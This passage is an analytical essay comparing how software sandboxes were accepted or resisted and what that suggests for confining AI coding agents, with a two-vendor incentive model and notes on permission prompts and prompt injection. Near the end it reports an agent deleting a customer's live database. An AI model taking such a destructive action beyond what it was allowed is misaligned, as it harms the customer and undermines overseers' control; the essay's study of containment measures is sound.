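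Adobe began adding Protected Mode to Acrobat, its program for editing PDFs, only in 2020. People use Acrobat for more complicated work than reading, often with plug-ins, so confining it probably risked breaking more. Adobe may also have put Reader first because it had more users and was more attractive to attackers.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who paid for the change | Who gained | Way around the sandbox | Access follows from what the user does anyway | Other demands |
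|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2008 | Google | Users, Google | Plug-ins, rival browsers | Yes, for uploads | None |
| Adobe Reader, 2010 | Adobe, some plug-in makers | Users, Adobe, Microsoft | An off switch | Mostly | None |
| Mac App Store, 2012 | Outside developers | Users, Apple | Selling elsewhere | For picked files | Store rules and commission |
| UWP | Outside developers | Users, Microsoft | Win32 programs | For picked files | New interfaces and design; at first, the store |
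| Flatpak and Snap | Packagers, developers | Users | Broad permissions, classic confinement | With portals | A new package format |
| Mac privacy prompts, 2018 | Users, outside developers | Users | Full Disk Access | For picked files; otherwise a prompt | None |
| Win32 App Isolation | Developers who choose it | Users | Not adopting it | For picked files | Microsoft's package format |
| Codex and Cursor sandboxes | Their makers, users who adjust them | Users, their makers | Full-access options | In the open project | None |
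| Cowork, first version | Anthropic, users' disk and battery | Users, Anthropic | Added later: local tool servers, screen control | In connected folders | A paid subscription |

The clearest difference between accepted and resisted sandboxes is who had to adapt the programs. Google and Adobe sandboxed their own programs, so they could decide how much protection was worth the effort and loosen the sandbox where it broke something important. Apple and Microsoft made that decision for developers who then had to rewrite their programs. Having a way around the sandbox can't explain the difference, since every system in the table has one.

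Acceptance also depended on how much an app had to do. DoOneThing's developer adopted Apple's sandbox easily, while Sourcetree's would have had to give up features that customers used every day. Most people open a web page or a PDF to read that one document, which suits a sandbox much better than managing dozens of projects does.

Edge and UWP both used Microsoft's AppContainer sandbox, so AppContainer alone can't explain their different results. The table has too few cases to separate the effect of a sandbox precisely from the effects of the other demands that came with it.

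### Two competing vendors

A vendor may want to keep a sandbox but fear losing customers to a rival that has none. This illustrative example uses invented numbers. Two vendors have 50 customers each. If only one vendor confines its product, 20 of its customers move to the unconfined rival. Being unconfined costs a vendor L through refunds, legal claims or lost reputation, with the profit from one customer as the unit. Each vendor's result is as follows:

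| | Rival is confined | Rival is unconfined |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor is confined | 50 | 30 |
| Vendor is unconfined | 70 − L | 50 − L |

Dropping the sandbox changes the vendor's result by 20 − L, whether the rival is confined (from 50 to 70 − L) or unconfined (from 30 to 50 − L). Whatever the rival does, the vendor therefore does better without the sandbox when L is below 20 and better with it when L is above 20. If L is 10, both vendors drop the sandbox and end up with 40 each, although they would have had 50 each if both had kept it.

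L depends on how much of the harm the vendor is liable for. Suppose the lack of a sandbox causes harm worth 40. If the vendor bears a quarter of it and its customers bear the rest, L is 10 and the vendor drops the sandbox. A law that made the vendor bear three quarters would raise L to 30, and the vendor would keep the sandbox.

A platform rule that bans all unconfined products leaves each vendor with 50 customers. A rule for one store, such as Apple's 2012 rule, has less effect because a vendor can leave. If a vendor loses 8 customers by leaving the store, it still comes out ahead by leaving and dropping the sandbox when L is below 12.

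Fewer customers leave when a sandbox uses fewer resources or is more convenient. If only 5 customers would switch, a vendor keeps the sandbox whenever L is above 5. Chrome probably lost very few users to its sandbox, because the same sites still worked. Microsoft is trying to reduce the burden of sandboxing agents on Windows with workspaces that adjust their memory and processor use to the agent's activity.

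The example leaves out the cost of building the sandbox, which would make dropping it more attractive. It also assumes that L doesn't depend on the number of customers. If a vendor without a sandbox instead loses a fixed share of its profit from each customer, dropping the sandbox raises a vendor's profit when that share is below 2/7 (about 29%) against a confined rival, or below 2/5 (40%) against an unconfined one. Between those figures, each vendor earns most by making the same choice as the other, so an early default could influence the whole market.

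### Why vendors and users accept the risk

Security economics studies how costs and incentives affect protection. Some people trace the field to a talk that Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, gave in December 2001, but Anderson wrote in *Security Economics* that the story is more complex.

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard*, a paper from that year, describes disputed withdrawals from cash machines. American banks had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks became careless. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security. In the two-vendor example, this is the effect of raising L.

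Anderson also argued that owners of software platforms avoid compulsory security because it makes work harder for the developers they want to attract. Microsoft's decision to admit unconfined programs to its store fits this argument well. Apple kept its rule, but it could tolerate losing programs from the store because they still ran on the Mac.

Customers often can't tell which product is safer. Anderson compared this to a used-car market where buyers won't pay extra for good cars because they can't recognize them, so the owners of good cars stop selling. The Mac's Finder doesn't show whether a program has a sandbox, so a developer who sandboxes a program well has trouble charging more for it.

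Users have their own reasons to resist. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people are often right to ignore security advice because following it takes more time than dealing with the attacks would. For example, if an attack affects 1% of users a year and takes each victim 10 hours to clear up, advice that prevents it completely is worth following only if it takes each user less than one second a day.

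A similar test applies to agent prompts. Suppose a developer spends a minute a day on them for 250 working days, or about four hours a year. If the developer catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the prompts save time only if dangerous commands would otherwise cause at least 31 hours of lost work a year. A developer who has never had an accident may reasonably doubt that the losses would be that large. But this calculation omits harm to other people, such as customers whose data an agent leaks, which the developer has less reason to consider.

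### Reasons to expect the same pattern with agents

Agents do open-ended work, which is difficult to fit into a list of permissions. The programmer Mike Hearn, posting on Hacker News as mike_hearn in June 2025, preferred running agents in a Linux container to using the Mac's sandbox, because an agent in a container can install software whenever it needs to. Desktop code editors had trouble with sandboxes for the same reason, which supports his view. But the container he recommended is also a sandbox. Open-ended work is a stronger argument against detailed permissions than against a simple boundary within which the agent may do anything.

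Competition is another reason. Rehberger (2025) argued in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* that the rewards for speed and winning outweigh those for security, and that companies become less careful when nothing goes wrong. In a post of the same name, Willison (2025) asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused serious economic harm.

Rehberger's argument fits the decline of approval prompts better than it fits the record on sandboxes. Most of the coding agents compared earlier no longer ask about every change and command. Claude Code now relies on auto mode by default, and Willison (2026) wrote that Anthropic was placing "a great deal of faith" in it. But Codex and Cursor, which compete with Claude Code, have kept their sandboxes on by default. OpenClaw became popular without one, though partly for other reasons. So far, rivals' defaults have not pushed every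 maker in the same direction.

Limits are also unpopular when people want agents to work unattended. Willison explained that an agent with a clear goal and suitable tools can often keep trying until it finds a solution, and every permission prompt interrupts that process. In *Agentics*, theahura (2026) admitted turning off Claude Code's prompts after tiring of pressing Enter every 30 seconds, despite knowing it was a terrible idea. The post's subtitle was "Easy, powerful, secure. Pick two." In *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, Alpert (2025) was unnerved to see others turn off the prompts but understood the temptation, because she usually approved the commands anyway.

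These complaints are mainly about prompts, and a sandbox can let an agent work without them. But an agent that meets a restriction at night may have to wait until morning. Its user will notice the lost hours, whereas unnecessary access may cause no visible trouble. Linux packagers had a similar reason to give programs broad permissions, so people who leave agents to work unattended may also keep the sandbox but loosen it.

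### Reasons to expect a different result

A sandbox can make an agent more convenient by replacing prompts. The creator of *Agent Safehouse*, a Mac tool announced in March 2026, built it to let agents run without interruption on the creator's own computer. Finding the minimum permissions took many hours, but other people can now reuse the results. Apple's sandbox gave Mac users no everyday benefit like this. In the two-vendor example, a sandbox that customers prefer would attract them instead of driving them away, and a vendor would keep it even if L were zero.

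A sandbox adds less convenience for users who already have Claude Code's classifier, which also removes most prompts and needs less configuration. For these users, the sandbox's remaining benefit is firmer protection, which is harder to notice than convenience.

Agents can also run on another computer. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, an October 2025 talk to Claude Code enthusiasts, Willison argued both for and against skipping permissions, and only the argument for it got a cheer. Willison thought the best sandboxes ran on somebody else's computer. Pulumi's *YOLO Mode Is the Right Default* recommends letting agents work without prompts, but not on a laptop. Pulumi sells tools for managing cloud computers, so it has an interest in this advice.

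Remote machines work well when a project can be copied to them, but less well when the user wants help with what is already on a laptop. Brightwave's *Giving a Cloud Agent Hands on Your Machine* reports that customers asked the company's research agent, which ran in isolated containers, to use their desktop folders and operate older programs. Cowork similarly now works in the cloud and can control the screen on the user's computer. These connections restore some of the access that agents lost by moving to remote machines.

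Well-confined agents can still affect one another through shared services. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison in October 2026, warned that personal agents connected through email, Slack or WhatsApp have the ingredients for a worm, an attack that spreads itself from one computer to the next.

Like Google with Chrome, agent makers write the program they want to confine and can adjust it to suit the sandbox. But they don't control the compilers, package installers and test programs that the agent runs. These tools resemble Chrome's plug-ins, which Google phased out, but agent makers could hardly do the same, because developers use agents largely to run such tools. Agents that work mainly through their maker's own tools should be easier to confine.

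Business customers may demand confinement. In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. According to an article from INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, "Replit" then became shorthand in the author's discussions for a set of requirements that included a sandbox, least privilege and explicit approval for destructive actions. Runloop, which sells sandboxes for agents, also published the article, so the author may have been more interested in these requirements than most buyers are.

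Businesses did not consistently favor confinement on the desktop. Many kept their Win32 programs because they depended on them, and Adobe let administrators relax Protected Mode for the same reason. Companies have had less time to build their work around unconfined agents, so they could set limits before their work depends on unconfined access. OpenAI already requires its own staff to use the Codex sandbox.

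Visible incidents can help confinement gain acceptance by showing customers a danger they might otherwise ignore. Adobe confined Reader when attacks on it were already common, while Apple asked developers to prepare for attacks that most Mac users had not experienced. Everyone could identify the company involved in the Replit incident, so the vendor suffered some of the harm through damage to its reputation. If an agent leaks a password and a thief uses it months later, the victim may never connect the theft to the agent, and the vendor may suffer no harm.
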